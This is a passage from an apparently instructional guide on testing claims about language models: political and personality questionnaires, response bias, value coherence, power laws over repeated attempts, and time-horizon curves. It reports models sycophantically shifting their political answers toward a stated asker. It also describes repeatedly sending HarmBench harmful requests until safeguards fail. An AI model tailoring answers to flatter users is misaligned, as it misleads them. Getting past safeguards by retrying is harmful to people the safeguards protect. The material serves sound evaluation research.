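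Groups should also be large enough to measure reliably, although partial pooling can help with small ones. A meaningless split can help check whether differences between groups are noise. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) grouped people's votes comparing models by language and task, then did the same with random splits and splits by hour of the day. The language and task groups showed much stronger preferences between models. If splitting by hour had produced equally strong preferences, the apparent differences between languages and tasks could have come from having fewer votes in each group.

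The tester must still choose a mix for the total, and equal weights for each group are not neutral. When no particular application supplies a target mix, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) by default removes questions from overcrowded difficulty levels to spread the rest more evenly. An even spread may bring a benchmark's ranking closer to those of related benchmarks, but a school whose pupils mostly ask easy questions should give those questions more weight.

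## Testing claims about a model's politics, personality and values

Claims such as "this model leans left" or "this model is agreeable" usually come from questionnaires that researchers wrote for people. Their items are questions or statements with a fixed set of answers. One item might be "I like to go to parties", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The tester converts each answer to a number, reverses the numbers for items where agreement means less of the trait, and takes the mean. On a five-point scale, reversing changes x to 6 − x, so a 4 for "I avoid crowds" counts as a 2 for extraversion.

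A model's questionnaire score is an average over particular items, asked in a particular way. Readers tend to assume it would hold in other settings because they interpret people's scores that way. They expect someone who scores as an extravert in a quiet test room to be talkative at a wedding too. But a model typically answers every item in one language and one format, without knowing who is asking. To find out whether this shared context affects the score, a tester has to repeat the questionnaire with one part of the context changed.

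| Check | What to change | What a stable score would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Asker | The identity the user states | The model adapts its answers to the user |
| Wording and order | The phrasing, the order and labels of the answers, whether there is a neutral answer | The score depends on the format |
| Direction of items | The balance between items where agreement raises the score and items where it lowers the score | The score measures a habit of agreeing |
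| Instrument | The questionnaire, or a set of concrete decisions in its place | The score is specific to one set of questions |
| Language | The language of the whole test | The score is specific to one language |

### Changing the asker

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models' political scores depend on who asks. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and questions from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, 25 from a political typology and 1,540 from opinion surveys. In April 2026, they put them all to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, without saying who was asking.

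They then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, this time varying how the asker described themselves. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". The experiment produced 30,990 responses, about 6% of them unusable.

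For each survey question, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the model's answer was from Democrats' answers and from Republicans' answers. This distance is how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other. The researchers then counted the questions on which the model was closer to Democrats.

| Stated asker | Share of the 500 questions answered closer to Democrats (range over six models) |
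|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's figure with no stated asker |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

With the conservative asker, all six models moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side. On the Political Compass Test, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), five of the six crossed the midpoint, while GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50. These shifts were large compared with run-to-run variation. When the researchers repeated the main conditions three more times, the models usually gave the same answer each time.

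The claim that the models lean left on average still holds after this check. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, every model leaned left on all three questionnaires. They did so on the Political Compass Test even though it has 36 right-wing statements and only 20 left-wing ones, so mildly agreeing with everything would score 0.26 points to the right.

The invariance claim fails because the model's answers lean in opposite directions for progressive and conservative askers. An average over equal numbers of each would hide this, because the leans would partly cancel out.

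### Does the default lean come from a guess about the asker?

Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the default lean is partly an adjustment to the person asking. In their view, a bare survey question is a sign that a researcher is asking, so the model gives the left-leaning answer a researcher would expect.

To test this, they asked each model which answer the asker wanted to hear on each of the 30 most partisan questions, then what its own answer was. With no stated asker, the models named the Democrats' favoured answer 75% of the time and the Republicans' favoured answer 11% of the time. They named the Democrats' favoured answer 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% of the time for the conservative one.

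The 75% fits their account, but it would also appear if the models attributed their own answers to the asker. Both answers came in the same reply, which may have made them more alike. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or similar in 94% of 353 descriptions, but they placed the asker's politics at 3.9 on average, almost exactly the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

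A more direct test is to present the asker as someone other than an academic. If the lean came mostly from the models guessing that a left-leaning academic was asking, it should largely disappear when the asker is an ordinary American or a retiree. On the 30 questions, presenting the asker as a conservative moved the models' answers 0.469 further from those of Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary American moved them by 0.035 and the retiree by 0.032, about 7% as far. A student doing civics homework made almost no difference. This suggests that most of the default lean would remain with non-partisan askers.

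The 0.035 is an average over six models that responded differently. GPT-5 moved by 0.143 for the ordinary American, about four times the average, while DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly in the opposite direction. The figures for single models are uncertain because there were only 30 questions, but the guess about who is asking may matter more for GPT-5 than for the others.

The researchers also report that all six models shifted more for the conservative asker than for the progressive one, but the ratio depends heavily on the measure. By their main measure, the models moved eight times as far for the conservative. Measured by share of questions, the shifts were 28–62 percentage points for the conservative and 10–17 for the progressive. Averaged over four runs, the progressive asker did not bring the models closer to Democrats.

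Ceiling effects could produce much of this asymmetry. A model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has less room to move left than right. The distance measure can also make a real shift to the left look like no shift, because once a model gives the typical Democrat's answer, moving further left takes it away from Democrats as well as Republicans.

Models that leaned further left by default moved further right when the user was conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience and are not just following an instruction. But with six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. Following an instruction could also produce the correlation. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. If all six models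 answered that way and ended up at the same political position, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest.

The wording is also blunt, since few people announce their party before asking a question. When the asker was a researcher at a conservative or progressive think tank, the pattern was the same but the shifts were smaller. In ordinary use, a model may get only indirect hints about a user's politics, and the experiment doesn't show how much those affect its answers.

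### How a habit of agreeing can look like a personality

Some errors are the same for every asker. A respondent may tend towards one end of the scale regardless of what an item says, which psychologists call response bias. Its best-known form is acquiescence, a habit of agreeing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate this bias from the trait that a test is meant to measure:

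answer = m + k × (t − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, t is the respondent's trait and b is the response bias. k is +1 for a forward item, where agreement means more of the trait, and −1 for a reversed item. The trait shifts answers to forward and reversed items in opposite directions, while the bias shifts them in the same direction.

Suppose three respondents take an extraversion test with a scale from 1 to 5.

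| Respondent | Answer to forward items | Answer to reversed items | Score from forward items | Score from reversed items | Score from equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Disagrees with everything | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Extravert with no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A test with only forward items can't distinguish the first respondent from the extravert. A test with only reversed items makes the same respondent look introverted. With both kinds, the tester can estimate the trait and the bias separately:

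trait = m + (forward answer − reversed answer) / 2

bias = (forward answer + reversed answer) / 2 − m

The respondent who agrees with everything has a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1, while the extravert has a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.

Making a test longer reduces the noise but leaves the bias, unless exactly half of the items are reversed. If a share r of the items is reversed, the expected score is t + (1 − 2r) × b, where t is the score without bias and b is the bias when no items are reversed. If a tenth are reversed, 80% of the bias remains.

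The bias also makes the test look more reliable. To check whether items measure the same thing, psychologists test whether respondents who score high on one also score high on the others. They often summarise this with Cronbach's alpha, which for n items with an average correlation of c is nc / (1 + (n − 1)c). If models differ only in how readily they agree, their scores on the forward items will be correlated. With ten items and an average correlation of 0.61, alpha is 0.94, which would normally count as strong evidence of a single trait.

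Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item test of five personality traits, along with 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of them choices between gambles. They compared the results with existing data from people, including 20,993 who had taken the personality test. People who agreed more with a trait's forward items tended to agree less with its reversed items, which describe the opposite of the trait, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Five models gave the same rating to all 300 items.

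Under the equation above, bias accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the difference between respondents, which is 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for people. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so the bias isn't simply a result of training models to please users.

The models' apparent reliability also depended on the share of items that were reversed. Across all 29 measures, the average correlation between items fell steeply as that share approached half. The relationship was nearly linear for the models (r = −0.95) and much weaker for people (r = −0.41). The models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on measures with few or no reversed items. On balanced measures, where about half the items were reversed, the average correlation between items was close to zero.

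The 81–90% share applies to differences among the 56 models in this panel, 46 of which are open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. If training had made all 56 equally agreeable, agreeableness would account for none of the differences between them, and bias would account for all the systematic ones. So a high share doesn't show that any one model's answers are mostly due to bias.

The ten proprietary models, which include versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open models, with an average bias of 0.23 compared with 0.48. The figure for people was 0.09, but it was calculated after averaging their answers, which cancels out individual habits of agreeing and disagreeing. On the personality test, the proprietary models' bias was about the same as the median for individual people on two traits and roughly twice as high on two others.

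A claim that one model is more extraverted than another therefore needs a balanced test, with as many reversed items as forward ones. The tester should also publish the forward and reversed averages separately, because a balanced score of 3 can come from moderate answers or from agreeing with every item.

### Changing the questionnaire and the language

A balanced questionnaire may still measure something narrower than its name suggests. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared two measures of political leaning in Switzerland. For one, Barmettler gave 66 models Smartvote, an online questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament.

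The other measure used 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Barmettler gave nine leading models the government's summary of each proposal, asked them to vote yes or no, and compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. One model refused to vote on 98% of the proposals in the main test, which left eight models.

On the Smartvote questionnaire, these eight models agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right, but on the referendums they agreed most with the centre. They agreed with the left-wing SP 4 points more than with the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. All eight moved in the same direction. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious when they face concrete trade-offs.

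That explanation is plausible, but the two tests differ in other ways. Smartvote has four possible answers, while a referendum has two. Some Smartvote questions are also fairly concrete, such as one on a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. And the models may have seen the referendum results in training. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority on 47 of the 48 proposals.

Memorised vote results could explain the shift to the centre if the centrist parties' recommendations matched the results more often than the left's did, although Barmettler argues that they couldn't. Votes held after a model's release can help test this. Two models had eight such votes each, and agreement with the results fell from 80% to 75% for one model and from 75% to 62.5% for the other. The drops are too small and the votes too few to settle the question.

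Two models also showed a response bias in the referendums. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, so its votes reflect a habit of saying no more than a left-wing or right-wing position. Because left-wing parties support more of the proposed changes, a model that usually votes no appears to move away from the left. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so this habit can't explain why they also moved away from the left.

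Changing the language affected some models' votes much more than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only 50%. Mistral's votes were 17% yes in German and 82% yes in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the time in Romansh. Each model voted only once per language, so some of the inconsistency may be random variation between runs.

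Models therefore still lean left on political questionnaires when the country and questionnaire change, but the broader claim that they take the left's side on policy does not hold when they are tested on referendums, whatever the reason for the shift.

### Surveys of cultural values

Researchers use similar surveys to decide which country's values a model reflects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 survey questions with known answers from 15 countries. They varied the format by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text.

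These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a low threshold, because averaging over many people keeps the countries' figures close together, and a single step on a four-point question is a shift of 0.33. But it is the relevant threshold for a study that matches models to countries, because if reversing the order of the answer options moves a model further than the typical distance between countries, the best match may depend on that order.

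Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models which applicant they favoured. They then varied the rating scale, whether they presented letters in pairs or one at a time, the role they gave the model, and whether they asked for reasons before the rating. Each change significantly shifted the preferences on at least three of six cultural dimensions. Some of these changes are substantive, since a model that reasons first may reach a better judgement.

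The researchers also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. When they grouped countries by only one or two dimensions, the groups hardly resembled those based on all six. The same was true of the human data, so a tester shouldn't generalise from a few dimensions for people either.

The researchers asked the models to answer as people from particular countries would. With a prompt from earlier work, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With a prompt optimised on examples of human answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. The models still didn't reproduce any country's views well, but their apparent inability to represent other cultures was partly due to the prompt.

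### Do models have coherent values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the more ambitious claim that language models have value systems, and that these become more coherent as models grow. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

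From these choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. They treated each utility as normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. A model's preferences are coherent in this sense if one set of utilities predicts most of its choices. No set of utilities can fit preferences that form a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle.

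The fitted utilities also implied some disturbing trade-offs. GPT-4o, for example, appeared willing to give up about ten Christian lives to save one atheist.

Some models tend to choose whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Very different patterns can produce the same average:

| Pattern | Chooses x when x is option A | Chooses x when x is option B | Average |
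|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers x in either order | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prefers x a little and option A a lot | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Averaging over the two orders, like balancing forward and reversed items, is a sensible way to estimate how much the outcomes themselves affect the choice, but it hides how much the order matters. In the second row, the model chooses x 60% of the time on average, but a user who lists x first will always be told x, and one who lists it second will usually be told y.

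Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model must choose between two options, always picking A, regardless of their order, indicates indifference. They found that utilities predicted choices much better after averaging over the two orders, and that strong order effects were rare in larger models. The strong effects that did occur were in pairs for which the model had no clear preference.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. If the model always picks A for a pair, averaging over the two orders gives each outcome 50%, so the pair counts as showing no clear preference by definition. Averaging should also improve the predictions whenever the model's attraction to A is unrelated to the outcomes, whether or not it reflects indifference between them.

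Their checks of wording offer better support for coherence. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the estimated utilities remained highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings and different labels for the options. They also changed little when the question followed long stretches of software code. So the averaged ranking is not just an effect of one prompt. But a correlation over many outcomes depends mostly on the large differences between them, so close comparisons, such as those between people of different nationalities, could change without lowering it much.

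Offering a neutral answer is a more direct test of indifference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

This reply covers only one model and one kind of comparison, and it uses average ratings instead of fitted utilities, so it doesn't refute the general claim of coherence. The forced choices may still be meaningful. A person who says all nationalities are equal may favour one when they have to choose, and training may similarly have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer without removing the tendency behind its forced choices.

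The claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally therefore holds when the model is forced to choose, but not when it can give a neutral answer. Which result matters depends on how the model is used. A system that has to rank patients for treatment faces something closer to the forced choice, while a chatbot asked about the value of life can decline to choose.

### Evidence for stable profiles

A model's answers can vary with the asker and the format and still differ consistently from other models' answers. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality and moral attitudes, five times in Chinese and five times in English. They trained classifiers to identify which model had produced a set of answers.

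The classifiers identified the model from its answers 81–83% of the time on runs not used in training, compared with 11% by chance. The best classifier trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones was right 78% of the time, and the best one for the reverse was right 73%. Each model's answers therefore have features that persist across runs and, to a lesser extent, across languages.

A model's answers can be recognisable without reflecting a personality. The models gave no valid answer to 13% of the items, even after five attempts, and the pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify the model 67–78% of the time. A model that always agrees slightly would also be easy to recognise. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias is stable within a model, especially within one type of test. A profile can be both reproducible and mostly bias, so their results are compatible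 with those of Shao and colleagues.

Other results are harder to attribute to bias. On average, the nine models scored above the midpoint for fairness and agreeableness, and below it for social dominance and sadistic impulses. A model that agreed or disagreed with every statement could hardly produce this pattern, so the models must be responding to the content. But the pattern is largely common to all nine, whereas the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured explains differences between models. The evidence is therefore stronger that current models describe themselves as kind than that one model is kinder than another.

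Shao and colleagues also repeated the questionnaires with different instructions. Much of each model's profile stayed the same, but some scores changed, particularly on moral attitudes. The second round took place about two months after the first, so updates to the models may have contributed to these changes.

Political positions can also be stable in some respects. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in political scores, and the phrasing under 2%. He also cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which models kept their original stance on up to 95% of topics when someone argued against it. A comparison between models may therefore still hold after rewording and counterarguments, even though Törnberg and Schimmel found that a stated identity can change the answers.

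Comparisons between models also need to be repeated with different askers. The six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment differed by at most 7 points in how often they sided with Democrats when no asker was stated, but by up to 29 points when the asker was conservative. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed the most. Comparing only the default scores would make the six models seem politically almost the same.

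## Testing the shape of a curve averaged over many tasks

Researchers also use curves to describe models, for example to show how quickly failures fall with repeated attempts or how success declines as tasks get longer. They usually fit a simple equation to results pooled over many tasks. Averaging can change the shape of a curve, so the equation may describe how the tasks vary in difficulty, though readers may take it for a law about the model.

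If a model's score on every task rises in a straight line, the mean score does too, and its slope is the mean of the tasks' slopes. Averaging changes the shape of most other curves. In the earlier example of a model that learns one task overnight each week, each task's score jumps suddenly, but the mean rises gradually.

### From exponential curves to a power law

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p.

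Now let p vary from task to task according to a Beta distribution, whose density is p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b). B(a, b) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small a means that many tasks are nearly impossible, and a small b means that many are nearly certain. The average over tasks is

mean failure rate = ∫ (1 − p)^k × p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b) dp = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

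The factor (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral is another Beta constant. For large k, the ratio of this constant to the original one is approximately a constant times k^(−a), which is a power law. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold then divides the failure rate by 10^a, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

When a and b are both 1, every value of p is equally common and the mean failure rate is exactly 1 / (k + 1).

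| Attempts | Failure rate on one task with p = 0.5 | Mean failure rate with p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 1.6 × 10^(−30) | 0.01 |

The two columns start at the same value but soon separate, because the model solves the easy tasks quickly, leaving increasingly hard ones. Among tasks it has failed k times, the average chance of success on the next attempt is 1 / (k + 2). This falls from 50% at the start to 10% after 8 failures and 1% after 98. The model's chance on each task never changes, but someone who saw only the pooled results might conclude that it gets worse at a task the more often it tries.

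The exponent depends only on a, which describes the hardest tasks. If a tester drops every task with p below 0.1, the mean failure rate becomes 0.9^k / (k + 1), which again falls roughly exponentially. After 99 attempts it is about 3 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100, although the model and nine-tenths of the tasks are unchanged.

### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems and safety tests

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain a pattern in two earlier sets of results. In one, the Pythia family of open language models made repeated attempts at 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. In the other, testers repeatedly sent 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counted an attempt as successful if the model's safeguards failed.

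For nearly every model, the negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law, about c × k^(−a), where k is the number of attempts. This quantity is close to the failure rate once most tasks succeed. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the fit gave c = 4.113 and a = 0.370, which means an average success rate of 1.6% with one attempt, 47% with 100 and 73% with 1,000. If every problem had the same 1.6% chance of being solved on each attempt, the model would solve 81% within 100 attempts and practically all within 1,000.

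On each individual problem, the remaining failure rate fell exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues present this as confirming the theory, but their method could hardly have produced anything else. They counted the successes in a large number of attempts, then used that count to calculate the chance of at least one success in k attempts. When k is much smaller than the number of attempts, a failure rate calculated this way is nearly exponential in k for any count. The real finding is that success rates varied between problems and many were close to zero, as a power law requires. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent a appears if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) near p = 0 and, under mild conditions, only then.

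The exponent is specific to both the model and the set of problems. It rose with every increase in the size of the Pythia models, from 0.194 with 70 million parameters to 0.370 with 12 billion, which suggests that the larger models had fewer problems on which they almost never succeeded.

Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception on the safety benchmark because its average rose faster than any power law would. Its safeguards failed at least once on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no tail of very hard requests to slow the rise. The theory predicts this result, but it comes from only one model.

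Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why benchmarks so often have such a tail. Designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty, and researchers are more likely to be interested in a neat power law than in an untidy curve. Neither reason guarantees that the next benchmark will follow a power law.

### The law of practice

Psychologists had the same problem with learning curves. William Estes warned in 1956 that a group's average learning curve doesn't determine the shape of its members' curves. He thought researchers could still use the average to test theories, because a theory about individuals also implies what their average curve should look like.

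People get faster at a task with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. Early work favoured a power law for this "law of practice", but Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued for an exponential in 2000. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the power law turned out to be an artefact of averaging over participants whose own results fit an exponential better.

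The choice of curve matters for theories of learning. Under an exponential law, each round of practice cuts the time a learner can still save by the same proportion. Under a power law, that proportion shrinks as practice goes on. A theorist who relied on the averaged curve would therefore have to explain a slowdown that might not occur in any learner.

The exponential also needed correcting. Both laws assume that improvement is fastest at the start, but some learners improve slowly at first. The results for a clear majority of the kinds of experiment in *Refining the Law of Practice* supported a delayed exponential, which allows for a slow start.

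### How to check a fitted curve

A tester who has a pooled curve should begin by plotting each task separately. An exponential is a straight line when the failure rate is on a logarithmic scale and the number of attempts is on an ordinary one, while a power law is straight only when both scales are logarithmic. If every attempt starts from the same state, the curve for a single task has to be exponential, so the tester needs only the success rate for each task. If the system keeps notes from earlier attempts, it may improve or get stuck, so the tester has to measure each task's curve directly.

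Results for single tasks are noisy, which is one reason to average. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, weighed the risks of fitting individual data against those of fitting averages. A tester can avoid choosing between the two kinds of fit by fitting the distribution of success rates over all the tasks at once, while allowing for run-to-run variation. Ignoring that variation makes the tasks look more different than they are. Even if p were 0.5 for every task, about one task in 32 would succeed in all six of its runs or fail in all six.

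The hardest tasks influence the curve most, and their success rates are the hardest to measure. A task with no successes in 1,000 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution that puts the right number of tasks in this lowest range, without assuming that the model can never solve them. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the pooled curve. On the real data, the two methods agreed closely for the mathematics problems and less closely for the safety tests.

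The fitted distribution and the single-task curve together predict the pooled curve. The tester can compare this prediction with results left out of the fit, such as success rates at larger numbers of attempts. If they match, the pooled curve needs no further explanation.

A more informative test is to run the same model on tasks with a different spread of difficulty, such as a set without the hardest tenth. The exponent should stay the same if the power law is a property of the model, but if the power law comes from the mix of tasks, the curve should change as expected from the new distribution.

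### What the slope of a time-horizon curve means

A widely quoted measure of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools, also depends on a pooled curve. The research organisation behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs of each. It then fits a curve to the results:

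success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log2(t / h)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, β is the slope, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averaged about 0.6 on the original set of tasks. At that slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, so an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks at its horizon and 35% of tasks twice as long.

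The 50% could mean that the agent has an even chance at every task of that length, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the others. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

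If the mixed third averages 50%, differences between tasks account for at least two-thirds of the variation in these results. The true share may be lower, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. With more runs, GPT-5 would probably fail at least once on some of the tasks it appeared to have mastered.

The distinction matters if an agent will be allowed to retry. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would complete 94% of them within four attempts. If it were certain to complete a third of the tasks, unable to complete another third, and had a 50% chance on the rest, it would complete 65% within four attempts and at most 67% with unlimited attempts.

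The slope is even harder to interpret. Each task has a single length, so there are no single-task curves to compare with the pooled one. The agent may fail longer tasks more often because they contain more steps, or because they tend to be harder in other ways. A shallow slope may only mean that human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for the agent, even if the agent gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. A tester could separate these explanations by writing several versions of each task that differ only in length.

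### Does an agent become safer from failure as it goes on?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain the curve, meaning that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute that a task would take a human. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, from 50% at the horizon to 25% at twice the horizon and 12.5% at three times the horizon.

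This model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible equation, the Weibull curve, in which the success rate is exp(−(t / s)^k) and s sets the time scale. Here k describes how the hazard rate changes with time, not a number of attempts. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on.

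The pooled data don't establish this, because if some tasks have a higher hazard rate than others, the average falls more slowly than an exponential even when the rate is constant within each task. Ord himself had pointed this out in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, and its success rate halves with every 8 hours of task length for one kind and every 30 minutes for the other.

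| Task length | Easier kind | Harder kind | Mean | One constant rate, matched at 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.002% | 25% | 1% |

A Weibull curve through the means at 1 hour and 8 hours has a k of about 0.45, which would suggest a falling hazard rate where there is none. Every Weibull curve with k below 1 is a weighted average of exponential curves, and so is METR's curve whenever β is below about 0.69. A pooled curve of either shape therefore can't rule out a constant hazard rate within each task.

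The hazard rate may still fall during a task, for instance because an agent makes fewer mistakes once it has understood the problem. Testing this would require evidence from within tasks, such as when in each run the agent made a mistake it never corrected.

Ord also points out that k is lower for people, at about 0.37, than for agents. But the human curve pools people of different ability, as the 2025 paper noted, and this lowers k in the same way as pooling different tasks. Each agent's curve comes from one model, so the extra pooling in the human curve may explain part of the gap.

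The estimates of k also changed little as models improved. That could reflect something all the agents have in common, but they also attempted much the same tasks, so one would expect a stable k if it mainly described how those tasks vary.

### When a pooled law still forecasts well

A pooled law can make good predictions without describing any single task. Suppose a model fails on 1 / (k + 1) of the tasks after k attempts, and new tasks come from the same distribution. An operator who doesn't know the shape of the single-task curves can still predict that the model will fail on about one task in a hundred if it gets 99 attempts at each.

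METR's trend may be reliable in the same limited way. Ord reports that the 50% horizon in METR's original study doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The two would grow at the same rate if newer models could handle longer tasks while the spread of difficulty among tasks of the same length stayed the same. The trend could then continue on similar tasks even if nobody could explain the curve's slope.

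Forecasts outside the range of the data are less reliable. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with success rates of 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. After 99 attempts, the mean failure rate is 0.0096, very close to the 0.01 that the power law predicts. After 999 attempts, it is about 0.00007, while the power law predicts 0.001, because by then almost all the failures come from the hardest task. If that task were impossible, the mean failure rate would never fall below 0.01.

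Time horizons have this problem at both ends. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the available results about equally well, but according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. METR explains that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks. At the long end, METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

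Applying the curve to a different set of tasks can require another assumption, that the slope stays the same. When METR extended the method to other benchmarks, it estimated the slope (β) wherever it had results for single tasks or groups of tasks. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half the models, because human time then predicts success too poorly. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, it assumed the slope of 0.6 from its original tasks. If an agent scores 80% on tasks that all take an hour, a slope of 0.6 implies a horizon of about 5 hours. The horizon would be 25 hours with a slope of 0.3 and just over 2 hours with a slope of 1.2.

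## Testing directions and neurons found by averaging activations

Researchers also average a model's activations across many inputs, and may conclude from the result that the model has "a direction" for honesty, caution or some other trait. This average can mislead too, because inputs that supposedly involve the same trait may change the activations in different ways.

### How researchers calculate a direction

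A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so one can picture an activation as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

The usual recipe for a difference-in-means direction has four steps. Suppose the trait is a preference for immediate rewards.

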